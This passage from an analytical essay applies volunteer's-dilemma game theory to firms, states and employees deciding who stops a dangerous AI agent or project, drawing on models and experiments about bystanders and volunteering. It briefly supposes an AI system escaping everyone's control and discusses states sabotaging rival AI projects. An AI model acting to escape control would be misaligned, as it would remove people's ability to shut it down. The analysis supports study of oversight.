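In all these models, a lone actor acts immediately unless preparation is reducing the losses from a shutdown or the danger moves too fast for a response to work. Shi (2025), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma With Procrastinators*, shows that people who give extra weight to the present may delay without either reason. They treat a loss today as worse than the same loss tomorrow by more than ordinary impatience would explain, and they feel the same way again when tomorrow comes. Because acting brings a loss at once and a benefit only later, they are tempted to put it off.

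In the model, a player multiplies all future payoffs by a fraction β, and by a further factor δ for each period of delay. The players know they will be tempted to delay again, so they can't rely on a promise to act tomorrow. Suppose δ is 0.99, and acting brings an immediate loss followed one day later by a benefit five times as large. If β is 1, meaning no extra weight on the present, a lone player acts at once. If β is 0.8, Shi's formula gives the player a 15% chance of acting each day, and if β is 0.6, only 5%.

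With two such players, each can also blame the delay on the other. If the cost is low or the two are about equally prone to procrastinate, there is an equilibrium in which both act at random, and the delay grows when either becomes more biased toward the present. A large difference between them can shorten the delay. The cost may be too high for the more biased player to act promptly even when alone, while the other is much less biased. In that case, the only stationary equilibrium, meaning one with the same probabilities in every period, leaves the task to the less biased player, who sees that waiting for the other would take too long. Shi gives the example of two governments that share a river and need one of them to host a research centre. The less biased government sets it up, possibly sooner than one of two governments without any such bias would have.

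A company whose managers worry mainly about this quarter's revenue might behave like a player with a low β. In Shi's model, though, waiting only postpones a benefit. If an agent does new damage every day or could cause a disaster overnight, delaying the shutdown does more harm, and the temptation to wait should be weaker than these percentages suggest.

### Refusing first and moving last

An actor can leave the burden of acting to others by convincing them that it will never act. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver to swerve. The same tactic works between two firms that could each stop the agent. A server company could make itself unable to act by signing contracts that forbid it to suspend customers without a court order, or by leaving nobody on duty with the authority to suspend them. If both firms do this before learning what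 the other has done, neither can stop the agent.

Even a small chance that a firm will never act can have a large effect on who acts first. Levin analyses a two-player waiting game in which each player has a small chance of being a type that never gives in. If two firms have the same costs, but one has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling ever to act and the other has a 1% chance, the second firm acts immediately 90% of the time. This shortens the wait, but the burden falls on the firm with the better reputation for responding. Over many incidents, each firm would have a reason to seem less dependable than its competitors.

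An actor can commit itself to waiting by not finding out what acting would cost it. In Morath's model, each of two actors can learn its own cost beforehand, and each sees whether the other has done so but not what it learned. Suppose two firms each face a cost that is equally likely to be $4 million or $20 million, waiting costs each of them $1 million a day, and a random draw after five days will pick which one must act if neither has. A firm that doesn't know its cost expects to pay $12 million if it acts now and $11 million in total if it waits for the draw, so it waits. A firm that knows its cost is $4 million would pay $7 million on average by waiting, so it acts at once.

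If only one firm estimates what a shutdown would cost it, the other firm benefits. Morath finds that when the deadline is short enough, there are equilibria in which only one of the two investigates its costs. With a long deadline, both are better off knowing their costs. This suggests that an AI company may have a strategic reason, apart from the effort involved, not to work out what shutting down a system would cost it.

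A known order of moves also determines who acts. Suppose three firms, with b at 10 and c at 3, decide one after another, once each, and see what the earlier ones did. If the first two pass, the third gets 7 by acting and 0 by passing, so it acts. The first two can predict this, so they pass and get 10 each. The last firm able to act is sure to stop the agent, but only after every other firm has had a turn. If each firm takes a day to decide, the agent runs for two days longer than necessary.

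The certainty also depends on the last firm being able to act. Suppose the other firms know that it will be unable to act with probability p, but cannot tell in advance whether this will happen. The firm before it saves c by passing but accepts an expected loss of pb, so it passes whenever p is below c/b, or 30%. The first firm passes for the same reason. The agent could therefore go unstopped almost 30% of the time, even though two firms could have stopped it and chose to pass.

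### States that might sabotage a rival's project

The order of moves can matter even more when there are several dangers and each act removes only one. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad, 2024) studies potential victims of raids who can neutralize some of the raiders beforehand. The victims differ in how attractive they are to the raiders, and they decide independently, in some cases one after another. The order in which they decide strongly affects the number of raids, which is lowest when the victims act in order from least to most attractive.

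This can happen in a simpler case than Konrad's model. Two raiders threaten a rich town and a poor one. Each raider attacks a different town, but if only one raider is left, it attacks the rich town. Each town can eliminate one raider, and would rather do so than be raided.

If the poor town decides first, it eliminates one raider, because the rich town could not save itself by removing only one and so would not act alone. The rich town then eliminates the other raider, and no raid takes place. If the rich town decides first, it does nothing, because eliminating one raider would make the poor town safe, and the poor town would then leave the other raider to attack the rich town. The poor town then eliminates one raider to save itself, and the other attacks the rich town.

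States could face a related choice if a rival's AI project threatened them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Root's game of mutual sabotage has only two states, the United States and China, so neither can leave the sabotage to another state. If several states feel threatened by the same project, each may hope that another will take the risk of sabotaging it.

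This is a volunteer's dilemma if one attack would be enough to stop the project and each state would rather attack than let it continue. Retaliation is then part of c, and it could be far larger relative to b than a firm's lost business. If c is half of b and three identical states could attack, the formula for a pending disaster gives a 40% chance that the project does its harm before any of them attacks. A single state in the same position would attack at once. The threat of sabotage may therefore deter less when more states can carry it out, because the project's owner can expect them to wait for one another.

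Konrad's result about order applies only to some of these cases. It could be relevant if several states were running dangerous projects, each act of sabotage could stop one of them, and the owners would use their systems against particular victims. Ideally, the least exposed state would then decide first, but it would also have the weakest reason to risk retaliation, and no authority could make it take its turn. If an AI system escaped everyone's control, it might harm all states alike. No state would then be a more attractive target than another, and the states would face the ordinary waiting game.

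Sabotage is also unlikely to be as quick or as final as cutting off an agent in the model. A state may learn of a rival's breakthrough only weeks later, which prolongs the danger, and the rival can spread its computers over many sites or rebuild them. If an attack only delays the project, the states must decide again who will attack next. The state that attacked first and suffered the retaliation will have a strong argument that another state should do it.

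## Unequal, hidden and shared costs of acting

Most of the calculations so far assume that every firm has the same cost of acting and that each firm that acts bears that cost in full. In practice, one firm may be able to stop a dangerous agent at a much lower cost than the others, firms may not know one another's costs, and acting may cost less when others act too. Any of these can change whether a larger group is more or less likely to stop the agent.

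### One firm with a cheap off switch

Suppose the three firms again choose simultaneously, each with b at $10 million and c at $3 million. The server company then builds a switch that can suspend a single agent without disturbing other customers. This lowers its c, and the other two firms know it. In the mixed equilibrium, the server company becomes less likely to act, although one would expect a lower cost to make it more likely.

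Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, worked out this equilibrium for actors with different costs and benefits. Write r for a firm's own ratio c/b. A firm leaves its choice to chance only if the probability that all the others stay out equals its own r. Multiplying the n conditions together gives the probability that nobody acts:

(r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>

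A firm's probability of staying out is this number divided by its own r, so the firm with the lowest cost, which has the smallest r, stays out most often.

| Server company's cost | Server company acts | Each of the others acts | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 45% | 45% | 16.4% |
| $2 million | 33% | 55% | 13.4% |
| $1 million | 5% | 68% | 9.5% |

If the server company had less to lose by using its switch, it would always act unless the other two acted more often, so in equilibrium they do. The model seller and the internet provider can then each rely more on the other to act. Both would always stay out unless the server company acted less often, so in equilibrium it does.

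Diekmann thought the result deeply paradoxical. If three bystanders see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can. In a price cartel, the firm that could punish a cheating member most cheaply is the least likely to do it. A larger b has the same effect as a smaller c. If all costs were again $3 million and a new law doubled the server company's b to $20 million by making it alone liable for the public's losses, the company would act 23% of the time instead of 45%. The chance that nobody acts would still fall, from 16.4% to 11.6%, but only because the other firms would act more often.

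This equilibrium would not exist if the switch brought the server company's cost below $0.9 million, because no set of probabilities would keep all three firms indifferent. The remaining equilibria would be those in which one firm acts alone, and some in which the server company and one other firm each decide at random whether to act while the third never acts.

The more natural prediction is that the server company acts and the others rely on it, because its low cost makes that equilibrium what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection leads to the same prediction through risk dominance, a measure of how well each equilibrium withstands doubt about what the other player will do. Suppose only the server company, with a cost of $1 million, and the model seller, with a cost of $3 million, can stop the agent. The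 server company does better by acting unless it is more than 90% sure that the model seller will act, while the model seller does better by staying out once it is more than 70% sure that the server company will act. Doubt about the other company therefore gives the server company a stronger reason to act than it gives the model seller.

Selten sketched a proof for Diekmann that, under the theory, the actor with the lowest cost volunteers however many others share the same higher cost. Group size then makes no difference, because the same firm acts whether there are two others or fifty. When Diekmann tested the game on students, pairs mostly behaved this way, but groups of five did so much less clearly. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports that unequal costs help groups. However, *Asymmetric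 Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, found that players do not necessarily settle on the actor with the lowest cost, even where risk dominance favours that outcome.

For a dangerous agent, this is the right model when one firm has an obviously cheap off switch, such as when the agent runs under an account that only that firm can suspend. There is always exactly one shutdown, at the lowest cost, which is the best result of any model in this section. But firms then have a reason not to build such a switch, and a firm that already has one may also have a reason to hide it. Suppose the model seller could stop the agent for $2 million and the other two for $3 million, so everyone expects the model seller to act. The server company then gets the full $10 million. If it builds a switch that lowers its own cost to $1 million, it becomes the firm expected to act and gets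 $9 million. The switch saves the group $1 million but leaves the server company $1 million worse off, before counting the price of building it.

### Costs that firms keep to themselves

If firms keep their costs private, nobody can identify the cheapest actor. Suppose each firm knows its own cost, and the others know only the range it comes from. Each firm then does best to follow a cutoff, acting if its cost is below some level x and staying out otherwise. Let s be the probability that any one firm's cost is above x. A firm whose cost is exactly x must be indifferent between paying x and risking b on the chance that all n − 1 others stay out:

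x = bs<sup>n−1</sup>

The probability that nobody acts is s<sup>n</sup>, or (x/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>, which is the formula for identical firms with x in place of c. For identical firms c is fixed, so the chance of failure always rises with n. But the cutoff x falls as n grows, because a firm with many others to rely on will act only if its cost is very low. The smaller x lowers the chance of failure, and the smaller exponent raises it. Which effect is stronger depends on how widely costs vary.

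The table keeps b at $10 million and the average cost at $3 million. Where costs vary, every amount in the range is equally likely.

| Potential actors (n) | Nobody acts, all costs $3 million | Nobody acts, costs of $2–4 million | Nobody acts, costs of $0–6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 26.2% | 19.5% | 9.8% |
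| 50 | 29.3% | 20.0% | 3.6% |

With the narrow range, larger groups fail more often, as they do when costs are equal. With the wide range, the chance of failure peaks at three firms and then falls. As the group grows very large, the chance of failure approaches the lowest possible cost divided by b, which is 20% for the narrow range and zero for the wide one. It therefore depends mainly on whether some firm might be able to act at almost no cost, and very little on the average cost.

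Weesie, who first showed in 1994 that uncertainty can reverse the effect of group size, also found that it can make each individual more likely to act. The same happens in the example with a group of ten, where each firm acts 12.5% of the time when all costs are $3 million, 15% with the narrow range and 21% with the wide one. In a pair, uncertainty makes each firm less likely to act. The rate falls from 70% to 67% with the narrow range and 62.5% with the wide one, because two firms that each hope the other has a low cost are often both wrong.

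### Why the firms gain even when they fail more often

In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) proved that when the costs of acting differ and are private, each member's expected payoff rises or stays level as the group grows, whatever that member's cost. This holds even though the group's chance of success may fall steadily. The payoff strictly rises for members whose costs are high enough.

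A larger group lowers the cutoff x, which cannot reduce any firm's payoff. A firm with a cost below x acts and gets b minus that cost. A firm with a higher cost stays out and loses b with probability s<sup>n−1</sup>, which leaves it with b − x on average. Every firm therefore gets b minus the smaller of its own cost and x.

When costs range from $2 million to $4 million, x is about $3.3 million with two firms and $2.3 million with ten. A firm with a cost of $2.2 million acts in both groups and gets $7.8 million. A firm with a cost of $4 million stays out in both, and its expected payoff rises from $6.7 million in the pair to $7.7 million in the larger group. A firm with a cost of $3 million acts in the pair and gets $7 million, but stays out in the larger group, where it also expects $7.7 million. Averaged over all possible costs, a firm's spending on shutdowns falls by about $1.5 million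 when the group grows from two firms to ten, and its expected loss from an agent that nobody stops rises by about $0.8 million.

Battaglini and Palfrey show that as the group grows without limit, every member's expected payoff approaches that of a member with the lowest possible cost, which here is $8 million. In a very large group, a firm for which a shutdown would be very expensive can therefore expect to do about as well as a firm with the lowest shutdown cost.

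The theorem covers only those who can act, and the public gains nothing when firms spend less on shutdowns. If an agent that nobody stops would cost the public $100 million, the public's expected loss rises from $11.1 million with two firms to $19.5 million with ten. If shutdown costs range from $0 to $6 million, that loss falls from $14.1 million to $9.8 million, and the larger group benefits both the firms and the public. A regulator could not tell these cases apart by asking the firms whether they want more potential actors, because they would welcome them in both.

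This is the natural model for companies that could each cut off an agent but keep their cost of doing so secret. Its favourable results depend on costs varying independently, which makes a larger group more likely to include a firm with a low cost. In practice, the costs may be correlated. If the agent schedules operations in hundreds of clinics, suspending it could be expensive for every firm, and adding a tenth firm would then do little to raise the chance that one of them could act at low cost.

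### Volunteers who split the cost

Firms that act together might also share the cost, for example by paying jointly for the legal defence. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied the case in which k volunteers split a cost c equally, so that each bears c/k. One of their examples is a committee of professors who want to veto money for student activities without becoming unpopular. Each professor who votes against it suffers less if others do too.

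Let q again be the probability that a firm stays out. A firm that acts expects to pay less than c, because others may share the bill, and the indifference condition becomes

bq<sup>n−1</sup> = c(1 − q<sup>n</sup>)/(n(1 − q))

The right-hand side is a volunteer's average share of the cost. For two firms this gives q = c/(2b − c). Larger groups have no such simple formula, but q is easy to compute numerically. The table uses c/b = 0.2.

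| Potential actors (n) | Nobody acts, each pays in full | Nobody acts, volunteers split the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 19.4% | 6.7% |

Sharing the cost cuts the chance of failure by about two thirds, but larger groups still fail more often. Even in a large group, a firm that acts has to plan on paying a large part of the cost. Each firm acts less often as the group grows, so the average number of volunteers barely rises, from 2.5 with ten firms to 2.6 with fifty. Weesie and Franzen proved that the chance of success falls with group size whatever the ratio of c to b. At a ratio of 0.4, they put the chance that nobody acts at 6% for two players, 13% for four and 17% for eight.

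The firms again do better in a larger group, while outsiders do worse. With b at $10 million, each firm's expected payoff rises from $8.9 million in a pair to $9.2 million in a group of ten, although the agent is almost five times as likely to go unstopped.

Instead of dividing the cost, volunteers can draw lots so that one of them bears all of it. A firm that cares only about its average outcome is equally willing to act under either rule. A firm that dislikes risk is more willing to act if the volunteers divide the cost, and one that likes risk is more willing if they draw lots. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risks over gains and take them over losses. Weesie and Franzen infer that dividing the cost should work better when volunteers are producing something good, and a lottery when they are preventing something bad, as firms facing a dangerous agent are.

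If similar incidents recur, the same firms might keep acting together without a formal agreement. In *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, Amir, Liu and colleagues find that such an understanding is easiest to sustain with one volunteer, hardest with two, and then easier with each additional volunteer. A lone volunteer has no reason to back out, since nobody else would act. With two, either can back out and leave the other to bear the whole cost. In a large group, each volunteer's share is so small that backing out saves little.

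### People who are safer together

As more people act, each volunteer's cost sometimes falls faster than it would if they split a fixed cost equally. A company can dismiss one employee who reveals that its AI system is dangerous, but it may be unable to dismiss ten. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, give whistleblowing and naval patrols against pirates as examples. In a coalition patrol, each navy can guard the waters nearest to it.

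One model of shared costs sets the benefit b at 1 and gives each of k volunteers a cost of c<sup>k</sup>, where c is below 1. If c is 0.2, a person who acts alone bears a cost of 0.2, each of two bears 0.04 and each of three bears 0.008. The total cost also falls, from 0.2 to 0.08 to 0.024, whereas an equal split would keep it at 0.2.

Let p be the probability that each person acts. Each of the n − 1 others multiplies a volunteer's cost by c with probability p and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − p. A volunteer therefore expects to pay c(1 − p + cp)<sup>n−1</sup>. Someone who stays out loses the benefit, worth 1, with probability (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. In the mixed equilibrium the two are equal:

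c(1 − p + cp)<sup>n−1</sup> = (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>

Write k₀ for c<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>, which is each person's probability of staying out in the ordinary game. Taking the (n − 1)th root of both sides gives k₀(1 − p + cp) = 1 − p, and solving for p gives

p = (1 − k₀)/(1 − k₀(1 − c))

The denominator is less than 1, so people act more often than they would if each bore the full cost. The probability that nobody acts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

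| Potential actors (n) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.23% | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.009% | 0.27% | 1.9% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.20% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 0.11% | 2.0% | 22.6% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Each person still becomes less likely to act as the group grows, but the group can become more likely to succeed. Amir and colleagues proved that c has two thresholds, at about 0.155 and 0.346. Below 0.155, each additional person makes failure less likely. Between the thresholds, adding people makes failure more likely at first and then less likely. Above 0.346, each additional person makes failure more likely, as in Diekmann's original game.

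When c is low, larger groups do better in this model because volunteers protect one another. The parameter c sets both the cost to a lone volunteer and how steeply that cost falls when others join, so a low c means a steep fall as well as a small cost. In the ordinary game, where every volunteer bears the full cost, a low cost alone does not help larger groups. With c/b at 0.1, the chance that nobody acts rises from 1% with two actors to 7.7% with ten.

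Because of that protection, extra volunteers can lower the total cost, which is lowest when either one person acts or everyone does. Everyone acting costs less in total than one person acting if c is below 0.5 for a pair, or below about 0.77 for a group of ten. For a pair, the mixed equilibrium, in which each person acts with some probability, also beats relying on one person whenever c is below about 0.38. With c at 0.2, the pair's expected combined payoff is 1.90, compared with 1.80 if one of them always acts alone. An arrangement that names one employee to speak for the rest would give up the protection of acting together.

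Within limits, the model suits employees who could each expose a dangerous system and who mainly fear retaliation. If speaking out alone would lose an employee half of what exposure is worth to them, c is 0.5, and silence becomes more likely with every additional colleague who knows. If the loss would exceed the benefit, nobody would speak out alone, and everyone staying silent would be an equilibrium. Amir and colleagues also list greater credibility as an advantage of acting together. But if nobody would believe a single report, the employees are in a threshold game, and the formula for p does not apply.

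The formula also assumes that the employees decide without seeing what the others do. Once one of them has exposed the system, the others have the benefit. A colleague who then came forward in support would bear a cost of c<sup>2</sup> and gain nothing, so a self-interested colleague would stay silent and leave the first employee to bear the full cost. Anyone who foresees this has the same reason to wait for someone else as in the ordinary volunteer's dilemma, unless the employees can first find one another and speak out together. Collective whistleblowing services such as the nonprofit Psst try to make that possible.

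## What people and AI agents do in experiments

In paid experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, larger groups are usually more likely than smaller ones to have at least one volunteer, although the theory predicts the opposite for identical players.

### Why larger groups usually find a volunteer

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over 20 rounds. In larger groups, individuals volunteered less often, but rounds with no volunteer were rarer.

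They explain this by noise in people's choices. The mixed equilibrium assumes that people respond to even the smallest difference in payoff. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose the better option more often but not always, and they choose the worse one less often when the difference in payoff is larger. *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) had already applied this idea to the volunteer's dilemma and to decisions such as whether to vote. The noise may come from mistakes or from motives that the researchers cannot observe.

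For firms that could each cut off a dangerous agent, a common version of the idea gives the probability of acting as

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−g/μ</sup>), where g = bq<sup>n−1</sup> − c

Here q = 1 − p is the probability that a firm stays out, g is a firm's average gain from acting instead of staying out, and μ measures the noise. As the group grows, the risk that all the others stay out shrinks, and g falls toward −c. Without noise, p would fall toward zero, but noise keeps it from falling below 1/(1 + e<sup>c/μ</sup>), so a very large group is almost certain to include a firm that acts.

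The table shows how often nobody acts when b is $10 million and c is $2 million.

| Potential actors (n) | No noise | μ = $1 million | μ = $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 19.4% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Noise makes pairs less reliable and large groups more reliable. With the smaller amount of noise, failure is most likely with three firms. With the larger amount, failure becomes less likely with each added firm, as it did in the experiment. Goeree and colleagues also found that some participants volunteered much more often than others, so they estimated a second version of the model in which people differ in their readiness to volunteer.

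*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups. Its 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share predicted by the mixed equilibrium.

| Group size | Predicted at €5 | Volunteered at €5 | Predicted at €8 | Volunteered at €8 |
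|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

People volunteered less in groups of 15 than in groups of 3, but volunteering did not keep falling in larger groups. A cost of €8 rather than €5 clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three, where the share of groups with a volunteer was 41% instead of 67%. An earlier study by Axel Franzen, with 203 participants and groups of up to 101, also found no steady decline as groups grew.

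Every larger group had at least one volunteer. For groups of 15, the equilibrium predicts no volunteer 48% of the time at a cost of €5 and 79% of the time at €8, yet all twelve groups had one. The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so their success is weak evidence by itself. But if each of 39 people independently volunteers 23% of the time, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 27,000.

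The larger groups also wasted a lot of money. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one payment would have been enough. Even so, participants in groups of 15 with the higher cost earned more than four times the equilibrium prediction, because they avoided the much larger loss from having no volunteer.

### Unequal and hidden costs

In the mixed equilibrium for actors with different costs, the actor with the lowest cost is the least likely to act. Healy and Pate tested this with 144 students in an experiment first described in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (2009) and later published as *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (2018). A volunteer raised everyone's payoff from $0.20 to $1.00, so the benefit b was 80 cents, and each player's cost was equally likely to be 20 or 60 cents. The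 students played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners each time.

In half of the sessions, players knew what cost each member of their group had drawn. The table shows how often players in pairs volunteered in those sessions.

| Player's cost | Partner's cost | Mixed equilibrium | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20 cents | 75% | 51% |
| 60 cents | 60 cents | 25% | 37% |
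| 20 cents | 60 cents | 25% | 92% |
| 60 cents | 20 cents | 75% | 16% |

Players with unequal costs did almost the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. They came close to the more natural equilibrium, in which the player with the lower cost acts and the other relies on that player. If partners chose independently, the observed rates imply that nobody acted in about 7% of unequal pairs, compared with 24% of pairs in which both players had the low cost. Unequal pairs were more reliable because the difference in cost settled which player should act.

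The difference in cost helped less in groups of six, where several members could have the low cost. Members with the low cost volunteered 53% of the time if at least one other member had the high cost, and 26% of the time if all six had the low cost. Members with the high cost volunteered only 6.5% of the time when someone else had the low cost.

In the other sessions, players knew only their own cost and the two possible values. They volunteered more often than players who knew everyone's costs: in pairs, about 57% of the time instead of 48%, and in groups of six, 36% instead of 27%. The statistical evidence for an overall difference was weak, however. According to Healy and Pate, knowing other people's costs mattered only when someone else's was low. Publishing each firm's shutdown cost could therefore help when one firm's is clearly the lowest, but could discourage action when several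 firms learn that others could act just as cheaply.

### How long people wait

*Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008) found that people who could choose when to act also volunteered earlier, on average, than theory predicts. Participants played in groups of nine, and everyone's payoff shrank as time passed. They volunteered more readily when volunteering cost less. But they differed greatly in how willing they were to free ride, and groups mostly failed to reach an equilibrium in which exactly one person volunteers, and does so immediately.

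A deadline does not guarantee that someone will act. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes for any one of them to make an investment that benefited all three. In about 84% of the groups someone invested, but two thirds of those groups waited until the last moments. In the other 16%, nobody invested.

Some people may wait because they resent giving others a free ride. In *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas* (Lin and Wang, 2013), participants volunteered more readily when their partner was a computer than when it was a person. Lin and Wang attribute the difference to envy. Companies may have more reason for such resentment than strangers in a laboratory, since a firm that pays for a shutdown also falls behind the competitors it protects.

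In an experiment described in a conference abstract, *The Effect of Observability on Volunteers Dilemma*, fewer people volunteered when they could see whether others had acted, but those who did volunteer acted considerably sooner.

### Volunteering at work

The largest of these experiments took place on a German online labour platform, where workers did not know they were in a study. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, paid workers €0.90 to rate 30 online comments, including whether they contained hate speech, which took 14.5 minutes on average. They then asked each worker to rate another 30. If at least one member of a worker's team agreed, everyone in the team received a further €0.90.

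Of the 2,142 workers who finished, 1,754 had been assigned at random to teams of 3, 30 or 300. Between 51% and 55% volunteered at every team size, and the differences were not statistically significant. A replication with 2,733 participants found nearly the same rates. In a team of 300, more than 150 people would therefore do work that required only one person.

The workers noticed the incentives. Of those whose bonus depended only on their own work, 68% did the second round, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus. The rate in teams was between the two, so some workers apparently hoped to benefit from someone else's effort. Afterwards, 93% also recalled the size of their team correctly.

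The workers' beliefs fit the theory badly. In teams of 300, they put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at 71% on average, although it was practically 100%. Those who thought it more likely that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, whereas a free rider would be less likely to. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers did not want to seem selfish to themselves or to their employer. Workers who had decided to volunteer may also have assumed that others were like them.

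The purpose of the work may have mattered too. In a further experiment with 338 people, some were told that the extra ratings would be used in research and others that nobody would use them. Among those told the ratings would go unused, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30. Among those told they would be used, it fell from 73% to 64%, a drop that could be due to chance. With so few participants, this is only suggestive evidence that purpose weakens the effect of group size. If it does, employees who see stopping a dangerous system as an important part of their work may be less inclined to leave it to colleagues. But an employee who acts against an employer's wishes may lose a career, which is far more than the quarter of an hour or so that the platform's workers gave up.

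### Bystanders in emergencies

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which a participant witnesses a staged emergency. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let participants overhear what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Participants believed that they alone could hear it, or that one or four other people could too. According to the textbook page *Bystander apathy*, 85% of those who thought they were the only witness helped, compared with 31% of those who thought there were four others. People who believed that others were listening also took longer to report the seizure.

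These rates describe individuals. Each session had only one real witness, so the experiment could not show how often a group would fail to respond. If five people each had a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, at least one would help 84% of the time, about as often as a lone witness would.

Campos-Mercade tested 80 participants in real groups in Copenhagen. A victim began each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders chose in advance how many seconds they would wait if nobody else helped.

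| Bystanders | Each one chooses to help at once | Each one chooses never to help | Someone helps eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most people who no longer helped immediately chose to help later rather than never. Campos-Mercade concludes that they mainly hoped someone else would go first, since people who felt less responsible would not have helped at all. The experiment also ruled out doubt about the emergency as an explanation, because every bystander knew exactly what the victim was losing.

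He attributes the success of larger groups to differences between people. About 30% of participants never helped in any group. If bystanders are drawn from such a population, the chance that none of them would ever help is 30% for one bystander, 9% for two and under 1% for four. People who enjoy being the one who helps do not seem to explain the result, because no participant helped immediately in every round.

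However, victims with a lone bystander received immediate help 61% of the time, compared with only 34% in the larger groups. Victims lost one point a second, so a short delay did little harm. If the whole loss had come in the first second, they would have been better off with a single bystander.

Recordings of real conflicts also show that somebody usually helps. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined 219 arguments and fights caught on street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. On average there were 16 bystanders, and about four intervened. At least one person intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%.

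Earlier studies had found lower rates of intervention. Two studies of police files found rates of 11% and 74%, while observers in bars recorded bystanders calming between 26% and 40% of assaults. Philpot and colleagues think that such sources miss much of what happens in a chaotic scene. But their definition of intervening was broad, since it included a calming gesture or touch. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* reports that the researchers acknowledge this limit, and also that some bystanders may have been drinking. The researchers also could not tell from the footage whether having more bystanders caused more help, because busy streets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

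Intervening was probably also not very risky. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-national CCTV footage shows low victimization risk for bystander interveners*, found that people who stepped into public conflicts seldom became victims. The recordings are therefore good evidence about visible emergencies in which a helper risks little, but weaker evidence about employees or companies that expect to suffer for acting.

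### Higher stakes and less obvious dangers

Helping cost one Danish krone in Campos-Mercade's experiment, and volunteering cost at most €8 in Kopányi-Peuker's. These experiments can test how people respond to the ratio of cost to benefit, but not whether one person in five would still volunteer if doing so might put a job or a large part of a company's revenue at risk.

Companies may also lack the noise that helps large groups in the laboratory. A participant can volunteer on impulse, but suspending an important customer may require several people to agree. If five managers must all approve a shutdown, and each would independently approve an unprofitable one 20% of the time, the company would act against its own interest only about once in 3,000 cases. Even a hundred such companies would provide little protection if each expected another to act. They could come close to the equilibrium without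 noise, in which larger groups fail more often. The bystander experiments would be a better guide if a single engineer on duty could cut off the agent.

Uncertainty about the danger may matter even more. In *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, Ng and Clifton (2026) review evidence that the presence of others most discourages helping when a situation is ambiguous and not physically dangerous. The effect weakens or reverses when the danger is clear and the witnesses can help. They attribute the bystander effect to fear of disapproval and compare their model with 42 earlier studies.

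In the model, each onlooker disapproves of an intervention with probability r, so the chance that at least one of N onlookers disapproves is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. If disapproval hurts a witness twice as much as approval pleases, the witness intervenes only when the chance of disapproval is below one third. When r is 12%, that chance is 32% with three onlookers and 40% with four, so the witness intervenes in front of three people but not four. Since nobody in the model expects anyone else to act, a larger audience discourages the witness only because it contains more potential critics.

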